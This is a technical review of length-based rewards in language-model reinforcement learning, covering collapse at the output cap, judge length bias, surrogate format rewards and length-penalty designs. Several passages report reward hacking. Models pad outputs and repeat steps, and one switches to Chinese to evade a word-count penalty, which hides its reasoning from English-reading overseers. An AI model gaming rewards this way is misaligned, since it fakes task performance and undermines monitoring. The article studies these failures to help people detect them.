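$$R = \frac{L}{L_{\max}} + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if correct} \\ -1 & \text{if wrong.} \end{cases}$$

In training, outputs grew longer, the model finished fewer of them, and accuracy fell, even though the formula gives the shortest correct answer a higher reward than the longest wrong one.

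One reason is that a truncated output usually has no final answer. If it counts as wrong, it earns $1 - 1 = 0$, the highest reward a wrong output can get. An output that stops after a fraction $f$ of the window and has a chance $p$ of being right earns $f + 2p - 1$ on average. After a quarter of the window, the model therefore earns more by running to the cap if its chance of being right is below 37.5%, and on a problem it can't solve, it earns the most by running to the cap every time.

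Solved problems can add to the pressure if the trainer normalizes rewards within groups. Suppose every output in a group is correct, half of them use 25% of the window, and the other half use 75%. Their rewards are 1.25 and 1.75, respectively, which normalize to advantages of −1 and +1. A group split evenly between right and wrong answers would get the same advantages under a reward for correctness alone. Although the length term is smaller than the correctness term, it alone determines the advantages whenever correctness doesn't vary within a group.

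Chen and colleagues also tried several less direct ways to encourage length. They trained only on questions where the correct outputs were longer than the wrong ones, or only on pairs of long correct and short wrong outputs. They also excluded truncated outputs from training, which is a common way to reduce noise but also removes the implicit penalty for running out of room. All of these methods lengthened the outputs, though excluding truncated outputs had the smallest effect. Accuracy fell with every method except a reward that counted words such as "wait", "verify" and "however", up to a limit of 20. The limit was meant to discourage the model from writing only those words.

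Chen and colleagues conclude that length should grow as a result of learning to solve problems, without a reward of its own. That is reasonable advice, but their explanation for the lower accuracy leaves open whether the reasoning itself got worse. Dividing accuracy by the share of finished outputs would help separate worse reasoning from truncation. For example, if accuracy falls from 60% to 54% while the share of finished outputs falls from 95% to 85%, about 63% of the finished outputs are correct in both cases, so truncation could explain the whole loss. The comparison is imperfect because outputs for harder problems are more likely to be truncated.

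Outputs can outgrow the window even without a length reward. Yeo and colleagues trained two models with a reward for correct answers alone and a window of about 16,000 tokens. Both models lengthened their reasoning until it reached the limit, and accuracy then fell, at some points to near zero. The share of outputs over the limit eventually leveled off below 100%, probably because truncated outputs received no reward. The cosine reward, which includes a penalty at the limit, kept both length and accuracy steadier. But it also encouraged padding, so the researchers had to add the repetition penalty.

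### Miscounting

Mukherjee's run may have failed because the reward and the cap used different units. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) mention a clearer case from earlier work by MacDermott and colleagues. The length penalty in that work counted words, and the models learned to exploit it by reasoning in Chinese.

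The likely cause is a program that counts words by splitting the text at spaces, which Chinese doesn't put between words. Translating 200 words of English reasoning into Chinese could then remove nearly all of the penalty without removing any reasoning. Unlike Mukherjee's digits, the translation is meaningful text, and a test of the final answers might not detect the problem. But the designer still pays for the tokens, and a person who reads only English can no longer follow the reasoning.

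A token count closes this loophole. If the designer does need a limit in words or characters, it is worth logging the average number of those units per token, because a sudden change means that the model is changing how it writes and not just how much. Ordinary English averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. In Mukherjee's run, the average would have fallen from about four characters to one, and if a model switched to Chinese, the number of words per token would drop to almost zero.

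### Requested lengths that the model doesn't follow

A model can also improve on its main task during a run but learn little about length. Jaghouar and colleagues wanted users to be able to set how long their model reasoned. Each training prompt specified a target length in tokens, and the reward was 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.0003 for every token by which the output missed the target. Targets ranged from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens in one run and from 2,000 to 10,000 in the main run.

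The rewards for solving problems rose clearly in both runs. The length penalties shrank much more slowly than in preliminary experiments with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the final models did not strictly follow the requested lengths. Jaghouar and colleagues tested their finished model only with the longest request, 10,000 tokens, so its benchmark scores are not evidence about length control.

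They do not settle the cause, but they suggest that the runs were too short and ask whether a heavier length penalty would have helped. The arithmetic gives some reason to suspect that the penalty was too light. It was large in absolute terms, since a miss of 3,333 tokens reduced the reward as much as a wrong answer. But all outputs in a group share one request, so training depends on how much their penalties differ. If lengths within a group have a standard deviation of 500 tokens and all lie on the same side of the request, the penalty has a standard deviation of 0.15. In a group with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the task reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. Correctness would then dominate the advantages, even if every output missed the request by thousands of tokens.

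Model size is another possible cause, but the preliminary experiments also used a narrower range of requests, from 500 to 3,000 tokens. The starting model had also already been through reinforcement learning, and Jaghouar and colleagues found it less stable to train than a related model that had not. To separate these causes, an experimenter could train the same model with several penalty weights and plot the average output length against the requested length. A flat line would mean no control over length. A line with a slope of one that lies above the requested lengths would mean that the model follows requests but consistently overshoots.

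### What to log

Someone watching only the average reward would have missed most of these failures. The average can rise while a model pads its outputs or switches language, and in a mixed reward it can rise because of terms other than length. The following measurements take little extra work, and most need only the outputs that training already produces.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Possible failure |
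|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs truncated | Rises well above the untrained model's share | Collapse at the cap or unfinished reasoning |
| Spread of rewards within groups | Falls to zero while the average reward is still poor | Collapse |
| KL divergence, per token and per output | Climbs steeply, or falls while the reward stays flat | Collapse, with only the KL penalty still acting |
| Share of repeated n-grams, counted in tokens | Rises together with length | Padding |
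| Stop rate: stop tokens per 1,000 tokens written | Falls towards zero | Outputs that no longer end by themselves |
| Characters and words per token | Changes suddenly | Miscounting |
| Each reward term on its own | The total rises but the length term doesn't improve | Weak length control |
| Sample outputs, read by a person | Digits, blank lines, repeated steps, another language | Any of the above |

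Once every output reaches the cap, the share of truncated outputs stays at 100% and the stop rate stays at zero, so neither is informative. The average probability that the model gives to the stop token can still change, so it would show whether a KL penalty was bringing the model back toward ending its outputs.

Some warning signs of collapse appear before the reward changes. In Jaghouar and colleagues' preliminary runs, the entropy of the model's token probabilities fell at first, then began to rise after about 150 steps, and every run collapsed soon afterwards. Gradient norms, which measure how large the proposed updates are, also often grew before a collapse. Strictly limiting the size of the updates delayed these problems without slowing learning much.

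No single threshold suits every run, so it is best to compare each run with the untrained model on the same prompts and with the same cap. The checks have to start early because Mukherjee's model collapsed within the first 1% of the data. An automatic rule could pause training when nearly all outputs are truncated and the rewards within each group are equal.

Reading samples is the least precise of these checks and probably the most useful, because it doesn't depend on guessing the failure in advance. Chen and colleagues noticed the unfinished answers by reading outputs. Adly and colleagues report that around step 526 of training, their model put double asterisks around nearly every word and added meaningless phrases. Their repetition term dipped at the time, but they could hardly have learned about the asterisks from that dip alone. Reading ten outputs every 50 steps takes a few minutes,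 and the ten should include some of the longest and shortest as well as a random selection.

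## What happens to quality when quality is not rewarded

Two studies measured answer quality after training with rewards that ignored whether the content was right or useful, and measured quality rose in both. Training can still make a model's answers worse, even when it avoids collapse and padding, because a length-only reward gives no credit for good answers.

### A reward for length alone

The older study set out to explain why models trained on human preferences write longer answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, started from versions of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, that could already follow instructions. They trained them with PPO, in which a second network estimates the baseline. The score normally came from a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. For the length-only runs, they replaced it with

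$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{L}{T} - 1\right|,$$

which is the bounded deviation from earlier without its lower limit.

The experiments used three datasets: WebGPT (general questions, with human preferences), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as preferences) and RLCD (conversations, with automatically generated preferences). The target lengths were 156, 250 and 120 tokens, respectively. On WebGPT, the cap on output length during training was also 156 tokens, so the reward was the length divided by 156.

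Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models judged quality by comparing each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 500 new prompts per dataset. The table shows the share of comparisons won, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
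| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 samples, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the one- or two-point differences between the two rewards mean little. That standard error does not include variation between training runs.

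The last two rows are controls. For the longest-of-8 control, Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers per prompt from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than the length-only model's but won only about half of their comparisons. Dropping the KL penalty made a clear difference only on RLCD, where the win rate fell from 64% to 51%. The three-point drop on WebGPT could be noise. On Stack, all four methods had similar lengths (248 to 257 tokens) and win rates (57% to 59%), so the results there don't distinguish between them.

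The repetition penalty used to generate the test answers may have made the runs without a KL penalty look better than they were. A repetition penalty makes a model less likely to pick tokens that have already appeared. If a model had learned in training to reach its target length by repeating itself, the penalty would have hidden some of that repetition from the annotators.

### How much of the learned reward's gain was length

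Singhal and colleagues tried the length-only reward because an analysis of their ordinary runs had suggested that length explained the gains in reward. They sorted outputs into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bucket before and after training. Suppose that short answers earn 0 on average and long ones earn 1, and that training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The overall average rises from 0.2 to 0.8 entirely because of length, since the average within each bucket hasn't changed.

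On WebGPT, the reward model's score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among outputs of similar length, so about 2% of the gain was unrelated to length. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks because training raised the average length on WebGPT from 100 to 230 tokens, so few buckets contained many outputs from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the average at 120 tokens. The share unrelated to length was 15%. This is probably the better estimate, although training had changed that model less.

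The analysis also divides up the reward, not the quality of the answers. If a longer answer scores higher because it contains more useful information, the analysis still attributes the gain to length. Two published examples, both from runs with the learned reward, show how much longer answers can differ in quality. One question asked which of four mixtures a magnet would separate. The starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups, while the trained model correctly chose iron and aluminum nails but added a long explanation, some of it wrong. Another question asked how software on a Symbian phone could detect an unplugged power cord. The starting model gave little more than links, while the trained model wrote a fluent paragraph about Android, the wrong operating system.

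The reward models were weak. On WebGPT, the reward model picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, compared with 55.7% for always picking the longer one. Across answers to the same prompt, its scores correlated with length at 0.72. Retraining it on data in which longer answers won no more often than shorter ones removed the correlation but cut its accuracy to 52.6%, close to guessing.

On Stack, by contrast, a reward model retrained in the same way kept an accuracy of 61.9%. The language model trained on it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and still won 57% of its comparisons with the model trained on the ordinary reward. A model can therefore learn something other than length from preferences, at least where the data contain a clear enough signal. The success of the length-only reward thus partly reflects how little the learned rewards of 2023 had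 captured.

### Length bias in judges and reward models since 2023

AI judges still favor longer answers. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and gave the same pairs to twelve AI judges. Ten of the judges favored the longer answer more often than the humans did. The human preferences serve as a baseline because the longer answer is sometimes better, so a judge that often picks it isn't necessarily biased.

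Without human preferences for comparison, it is harder to tell whether a judge favors longer answers out of bias or because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied AI judges of medical answers and adjusted for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of questions and up to three places better in simulated conversations. Some of that improvement may be deserved, since a longer medical answer can cover more of what a patient needs to know.

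Reward models have changed in how they treat length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on grade-school mathematics. For each problem they took a wrong answer, averaging about 184 words, and a correct one, averaging about 171, and had a language model expand the correct one to about 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. All five had a significant bias, but not in the same direction. An older model preferred the correct answer far more often when it was long. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, had overcorrected and penalized the long version.

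Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on conversations, using a 2025 reward model from the group that had overcorrected in Fein and colleagues' test. Qwen3-4B's average answer on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, grew from 1,139 tokens to 2,374, although one would expect such a reward model to shorten answers. The two studies' results are compatible because this reward model's scores still rose with length on a broad set of prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.27. A reward model can penalize padding in mathematics and still favor long answers in conversation, so a single figure for its length bias can mislead.

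The 2023 result may well therefore reflect a bias in the judge. Singhal and colleagues acknowledged that their simulated annotators might favor length, and no human compared the answers.

### Rewarding format and length in mathematics

Mathematics avoids that problem because a program can check the final answer. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and never told it whether an answer was right. One reward gave a point when the output contained a box with a valid mathematical expression, even if the expression was the wrong answer. A second reward added a term for length. If $x$ is the output's length as a fraction of the maximum and $p$ is the position of the peak, normally 0.5, the term is

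$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x \le p \\[2mm] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x > p. \end{cases}$$

The length term rises from 0 for an empty output to 1 at the peak length, then falls to −1 at the maximum length. An output in the wrong format could never receive a total reward above zero, whatever its length.

Xin and colleagues also tried a version that connects the same three values with straight lines. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after training on DeepScaleR, a set of 17,000 problems. AMC, like AIME, is a mathematics competition.

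| Reward | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 16.7 | 50.8 | 42.2 | 36.6 |
| Format only | 26.7 | 72.6 | 55.4 | 51.6 |
| Format plus length | 33.3 | 76.8 | 60.2 | 56.8 |
| Format plus length, straight lines | 26.7 | 72.2 | 54.2 | 51.0 |
| Correct answers | 26.7 | 74.6 | 57.8 | 53.0 |

Rewarding format alone produced a gain of 15 points, most of it within the first 15 training steps. Adding the length reward appears to raise the gain to 20 points and to put the model ahead of the one trained on correct answers.

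The lead of format plus length over the correctness reward is weak evidence. AIME has 30 problems, so the 6.7-point gap there amounts to two problems. Because the average gives each test equal weight, those two problems account for 2.2 points of the 3.8-point lead. Across all 613 problems, the scores imply 444 solved with format plus length, 429 with the correctness reward and 417 with format only. After training on the MATH training set instead, the counts were 422, 420 and 416. Format plus length still led the average by 3.6 points, but only because it solved four more AIME problems.

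The evidence that the length term helps is weaker than Xin and colleagues suggest. The straight-line version scored slightly below format only, so the length term added nothing in that run. Its score was also close to the correctness reward's, which they take as a sign that the exact shape doesn't matter. Four other runs all scored above format only, with averages between 55.0 and 57.4. In three of them, the smooth curve peaked at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 of the maximum, and in the fourth, GRPO's clipping was disabled. The length term probably helps this model a little, but repeating the format-only run a few times would test this better than trying more curves.

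Adding the length term to the format reward also raised the average score of all five other models trained, by between 0.1 and 5.3 points. The correctness reward still gave the highest average on three of them, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, a Llama model and a Mistral model. The Llama model averaged 30.4 with the format reward alone, 35.7 with the length term added and 38.7 with the correctness reward.

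Contamination of the Qwen models is less of a worry here than for some results on MATH500, because Xin and colleagues also report results on three tests they consider uncontaminated. The average score on those tests was 5.2 for the untrained model, 14.6 for the model rewarded for format only, 18.8 for the one rewarded for format and length, and 16.3 for the one rewarded for correct answers. Adding the length reward to the format reward raised the score on two of the tests and lowered it slightly on the third.

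The most serious gap is that no run rewarded length alone, so we can't say how a length-only reward would have affected this model's mathematics. The model might have done badly, because early in training its outputs often repeated the answer box many times. The format reward helped remove this repetition, whereas a length-only reward would have reinforced it.

### Why quality rose

These results have at least four possible explanations: the judges favor length, longer answers really are better, the KL penalty keeps the text sensible, and training brings out skills the model already had. These can all be partly true, and the controls test some much better than others.

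#### The judge favors length

The longest-of-8 control is the best test of this explanation. If the simulated annotators just preferred longer answers, the longest samples should have won more often than the length-only model's shorter answers on WebGPT and RLCD. Instead, the longest samples won 48% and 52% of the time, while the length-only model won 56% and 64%. The longest samples may have been bad enough to cancel a bias toward length, but that bias can't by itself explain why shorter answers did better. On Stack, it could explain the entire gain.

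It has no bearing on Xin and colleagues' scores, because a program compared the final answers with an answer key.

#### Longer answers are better near the starting point

A model whose answers are too short for the question may improve when it writes more. On Stack, picking the longest sample worked as well as training, so longer answers either were better or looked better to the annotators.

On the other two datasets, the same control gives a direct test of the earlier prediction that a length-only reward leaves the content at a given length unchanged. Because choosing the longest of eight samples depends only on length, two answers of equal length keep the relative frequencies they had in the starting model, as they do in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If PPO had only changed how often each length occurred, any difference in quality between the length-only model and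 the longest samples would have to come from their different mixes of lengths.

Length alone could still explain the gain if answers of 118 tokens are better than answers of 100, while answers of 141 tend to ramble. Singhal and colleagues instead interpret the result to mean that PPO also changed what the model wrote at a given length. Choosing the longest of fewer samples would test which explanation is right. If lengths for each prompt follow a bell curve, the longest of two samples on WebGPT would average about 116 tokens, and the longest of three or four on RLCD about 94 or 101, close to the length-only model's 118 and 98. If these samples matched the length-only model's win rates of 56% and 64%, length would explain the gain. If they stayed near 50%, training must have changed the content.

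In mathematics, accuracy was similar when the reward peaked anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 of the maximum length. With the peak at 0.1, outputs kept getting shorter, and accuracy rose at first and then declined. With the peak at the maximum, outputs soon hit the limit and were cut off. These results are consistent with the model needing enough room to finish its reasoning but gaining little from extra room.

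#### The KL penalty keeps the text sensible

Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive text, because such text is far from what the starting model would write, and so pushes the model to fill the extra length with description. The RLCD run without the penalty fits this idea. But its answers averaged 163 tokens against a target of 120, compared with 98 for the run with the penalty, so its lower win rate may come partly from answers that were too long.

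The penalty can stop quality from falling because it holds the policy near the starting model, but it doesn't favor answers better than the starting model's. It therefore can't explain by itself why the trained model beat the starting model. That would also require longer answers to have been better to begin with, or training to have improved the model in some other way.

Xin and colleagues' experiments don't help here. They used a very small β of 0.001 and report no run without the penalty.

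#### Training brings out existing skill

Xin and colleagues favor this explanation, mainly because training barely changed how many problems the model could solve when given 64 tries at each. On MATH500, the untrained model solved 94.0% of problems at least once in 64 tries, but only 50.8% with a single greedy answer. After training, the 64-try score was between 94.0% and 94.4% with every reward. The untrained model could already produce nearly all the solutions, and training made them come up on the first try.

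On AIME, the 64-try scores were 63.3% for the untrained model, 66.7% with either of the rewards that ignored correctness, and 73.3% with the correctness reward. The format-plus-length model lost its lead over the correctness model and fell two problems behind. That gap is too small to show that rewarding correct answers extends what a model can solve, but it doesn't support the idea that format and length rewards can replace a correctness reward.

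Much of the skill that training brought out was in presenting answers. In a separate comparison on MATH500, Xin and colleagues sampled answers instead of choosing them greedily, and recorded the share of outputs with a valid box and the share with the right answer.

| Reward | Valid format | Right answer | Right among valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 87.3% | 61.7% | 70.7% |
| Format only | 96.3% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
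| Correct answers | 95.0% | 74.0% | 77.9% |

The last column divides the second by the first and assumes that an answer without a valid box never counted as right. On that assumption, the format reward mostly made unreadable answers readable to the checker. Accuracy among readable answers rose by about two points with the format reward, compared with seven with the correctness reward. The comparison didn't include the length term.

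The untrained baseline depends on the decoding method. The untrained model scored 61.7% with sampling, eleven points more than with greedy decoding. The format reward added 8 points with sampling and about 22 with greedy decoding.

None of this is specific to length. The coin-toss rewards in *Spurious Rewards* also produced large gains for the same model. Clipping may explain those gains, but Xin and colleagues rule it out for their own result, because their run without clipping did nearly as well. However, neither they nor Singhal and colleagues trained with random rewards under their own settings. Training by itself can make a model more consistent, which would help when the test samples its answers. Training with the shuffled length reward described earlier would measure that effect in both experiments, and it is the most useful control missing from both.

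### Measuring quality at matched length

Comparing answers of matched length tests whether training changed the content as well as the length. Experimenters should report the ordinary comparison too, because users receive answers at their actual length, and a wordy answer may be worse for them even if it is excellent for its length.

Scores that are adjusted for length can disagree sharply with scores that aren't. After the training run that doubled the length of Qwen3-4B's answers, its score on Arena-Hard, which Li and colleagues didn't adjust for length, rose from 66.6 to 85.8. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, fell from 40.1 to 33.9. The two tests also use different prompts, so the adjustment may not explain the whole reversal, and an 8-billion-parameter model improved on both. But a second run of the smaller model, with a length term in its reward,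 scored 85.9 on Arena-Hard with answers of only 1,377 tokens, so most of the extra length in the first run wasn't needed to reach that score.

Adjusting for length by regression takes little work and uses every answer. But if one model writes 500 tokens and the other 75, their answers don't overlap in length, so the adjustment depends entirely on the assumed shape of the relationship between length and score. The adjustment also removes any benefit of having room to say more, so it can make a useful longer answer look no better than a short one.

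Selecting samples from the untrained model avoids the first problem, provided the model sometimes writes answers of the right length. For each post, an experimenter could generate one summary with the tutorial's short model, which averaged 75 tokens, and 64 with the untrained model, then keep the one of the 64 closest in length to the short model's summary. A judge would then compare the two summaries without knowing which model wrote which. If the length reward changed only the length, each model should win about half of the comparisons.

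This works less well for the model that averaged 503 tokens, because the untrained model may almost never write a summary that long. Prompting the untrained model for 500 tokens would produce longer summaries, but it would also change their content. Where the lengths don't overlap, saying so is better than extrapolating.

Matching lengths exactly also makes the judge's length bias largely irrelevant. If the lengths still differ, the experimenter should measure the bias first. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures it as the judge's accuracy on pairs in which the better answer is longer, minus its accuracy on pairs in which the better answer is shorter. A judge that scored 80% on the first kind and 60% on the second would have a bias of 20 points. Fein and colleagues' method of expanding a correct answer gives suitable pairs, but they should come from the task being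 tested, since the direction of the bias can change between mathematics and conversation.

Both the judge and the experimenter need to examine the trained model's own outputs. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether correcting a reward for length has worked, because training moves the model towards answers that the set may not contain. They subtracted a length penalty from a learned reward while training a small Llama model, with four seeds at each penalty strength. Answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Its multiple-choice score stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

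For this reason, one overall verdict per pair isn't enough. Checking factual accuracy, coverage of the source and expressed confidence separately would have exposed the problem in that experiment, but a multiple-choice test alone would have missed it. For summaries, a person or a program can list the main points of each post in advance, then count how many of them the summary includes and how many of the summary's claims the post contradicts.

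The number of prompts matters as much as the method. If ties are rare, it takes about 800 prompts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50%. With the tutorial's 50 prompts, the true win rate would have to be about 70% to have the same chance of being detected.

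## Adding a length term to a reward for correct answers

Developers who want shorter outputs usually still want correct answers, so the common fix is to reward correctness and add a length term. This can still fail, as in early experiments for *Think Right* (2025), where simply favoring shorter answers sharply reduced both length and accuracy. The outcome depends a lot on how the reward combines the two terms.

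### When a short wrong answer wins

Suppose a model answers the same problem twice. The correct answer takes 800 tokens and the wrong one takes 100. The simplest reward subtracts λ for every token:

$$R = c - \lambda L,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correct answer earns $1 - 800\lambda$ and the wrong one earns $-100\lambda$, so the wrong answer wins once λ exceeds 1/700, or about 0.0014. At λ = 0.002, the rewards are −0.6 and −0.2, and training favors the wrong answer.

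A gated penalty avoids this by charging only correct answers:

$$R = c\,(1 - p(L)).$$

As long as the penalty $p$ stays below 1, a correct answer receives a higher reward than a wrong one, which receives zero.

Under GRPO, a smaller λ doesn't weaken the length penalty when every answer in a group is wrong. The additive reward is then just $-\lambda L$, and λ cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Four wrong answers of 100, 300, 500 and 900 tokens get advantages of 1.18, 0.51, −0.17 and −1.52 whether λ is 0.001 or 0.000001. Any λ above zero therefore pushes the model equally hard towards shorter answers on problems it never solves, where it may need more reasoning.

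With a gated penalty, all the rewards in a group of wrong answers are zero, so the length term has no effect. But λ still cancels when every answer is correct, so the gated reward favors the shortest answer at full strength, however small the penalty.

### A target in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a requested length $T$ in each prompt and used an additive penalty for missing it:

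$$R = c - \alpha\,|T - L|, \quad \alpha = 0.0003.$$

They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was already good at mathematical reasoning and trained it for 700 steps on requests for outputs of 100 to 4,000 tokens. Jaghouar and colleagues later used the same penalty with much less success.

On mathematics, L1's average output length was within about 3% of the requested length. On other subjects, the error was 20% to 40%. Overshoots and undershoots cancel in this average, but not in the root-mean-square error, which was 18% on mathematics and fell to 10% with longer training. Accuracy was about one point below that of a copy trained with the same 4,000-token cap but no length term.

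An exact length target may also require more tokens than a problem needs. If the target is 3,600 tokens, a correct 300-token answer earns a reward of only 0.01. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recommendation model, warns that a model can reach such a target by repeating itself.

Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a second version, L1-Max, for another 120 steps with the request as an upper limit:

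$$R = c \cdot \text{clip}(\alpha(T - L) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1).$$

The clip keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, and a shorter one earns more. L1-Max matched the accuracy of the copy trained without a length term. It averaged 46.2% on four mathematics tests at about 720 tokens per answer, while an ordinary Qwen model of the same size averaged 41.0% at 752 tokens, so L1-Max had evidently learned to reason briefly and not just to stop early.

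### Charging only correct answers

In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) compare each correct answer with the other correct answers to the same problem. Their reward is

$$R = c\left[1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L - \mu}{s}\right)\right],$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths, and $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.90. One that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.946, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.854.

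They trained two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, for about 100 steps. For the larger model, α = 0.1 cut the average length on MATH500 from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by one point. On AIME 2024, α = 0.2 cut it from about 14,000 to 9,000 and lowered accuracy by two points. Training with α = 0 also shortened the outputs, so the penalty caused only part of these reductions. Compared with that control, α = 0.2 reduced token use by 22% on AIME and 77% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

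Arora and Zanette prove that the best policy under this reward still solves every problem, but they assume that the model can learn a correct answer to each one. A real model often has to choose between methods that only sometimes work. Suppose a long method is right 90% of the time and a short one 82%, and that their answers are one standard deviation longer and shorter than the mean, respectively. At α = 0.2, the long method has an expected reward of about 0.77 and the short one about 0.78. Training then favors the less accurate method, even though a wrong answer never earns more than a correct one.

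The method also depends on leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, because that division would cancel α whenever every answer in a group is correct. When Arora and Zanette included the division, length and accuracy both fell sharply.

Li and colleagues probably ran into this problem when they later tested the reward, because they used a standard GRPO trainer. After 800 steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 76.0% of MATH500 problems with α = 0.01 and 60.5% with α = 0.2, compared with 87.2% without a penalty. Its outputs averaged 1,349 tokens at the lower α and 1,265 at the higher. Raising α twentyfold barely changed the length, as one would expect if normalization cancels α.

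Li and colleagues instead attribute the low accuracy to the division by $s$. On easy problems, correct answers have similar lengths, so $s$ is small and a few extra tokens can lower the reward as much as thousands would on a hard problem. Both explanations fit the result, but it is weak evidence about the reward without normalization, which is how Arora and Zanette meant it to be used.

### How wrong answers affect the penalty

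Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, object to computing correctness and length in a single advantage. They consider a reward of $1 - \gamma L$ for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. If $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, with a mean length of $\mu$, a correct answer's advantage before normalization is

$$A = \left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(L - \frac{n}{G}\,\mu\right).$$

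If two of eight answers are correct and those two average 1,000 tokens, the formula compares each correct answer with a length of 250 tokens. It therefore penalizes a correct answer of average length for 750 tokens. Peng and colleagues call this the dilution of the length baseline and argue that it penalizes correct answers too heavily.

The same formula can be rearranged:

$$A = \left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right)(1 - \gamma\mu) - \gamma(L - \mu).$$

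The last term compares correct answers only with one another, as Peng and colleagues intend. Wrong answers affect only the first term, which is the same for every correct answer in the group. Dilution therefore weakens the push towards correct answers when solutions are long, but it doesn't distort the choice among correct answers.

They also argue that a fixed γ penalizes length too much on hard problems and too little on easy ones. Their method computes a separate length advantage among the correct answers and multiplies it by $n/G$, so the penalty nearly vanishes on problems that the model rarely solves. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with average token counts in brackets.

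| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length term | 85.1% (1,921) | 86.1% (4,166) | 25.0% (11,202) |
| GRPO with a linear penalty | 76.1% (421) | 84.3% (3,069) | 23.3% (10,160) |
| Peng and colleagues' method | 85.0% (1,211) | 86.2% (3,248) | 26.5% (9,616) |

The linear penalty did the most damage on GSM8K, the easiest test, where a penalty that is too lenient should have done the least. GRPO's normalization explains this better than leniency does, because easy problems produce many groups in which every answer is correct, and the linear-penalty run was the only one of the three that used that normalization.

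Two further runs each removed one part of the method. Without the scaling by difficulty, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell to 21.9%, a drop of fewer than two of the test's 30 problems. Putting the wrong answers back into the length comparison gave longer outputs on MATH500 (3,973 tokens) and about the same accuracy (86.5%). In practice, dilution seems to have weakened the pressure for brevity and did not punish correct answers too heavily.

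### Truncation with better optimization

*DLER* (Liu, Dong et al., 2025) argues that the optimizer matters more than the penalty formula. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer within 4,000 tokens and 0 for anything else. When every answer in a group is correct and within the limit, the reward doesn't push the model to write shorter answers. But correct answers over the limit get 0, and at the start of training about half the problems had no rewarded output in 16 attempts.

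The trainer modifies GRPO in three ways. It divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so it no longer magnifies small differences within a group that has little variation. It raises the upper clipping limit, because the old limit often blocked updates to words such as "wait" and "alternatively". It also discards problems whose outputs all earn 0 or all earn 1, and replaces them with others.

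With these changes, the average output length of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on five mathematics tests fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405. Accuracy rose slightly on all five, for example from 55.4% to 55.6% on AIME 2024. Liu, Dong and colleagues then tried several other length penalties with the same optimizer. These gave different trade-offs between length and accuracy, but none was clearly better than truncation on both. Training with truncation also took the least compute, because generation stops at the limit.

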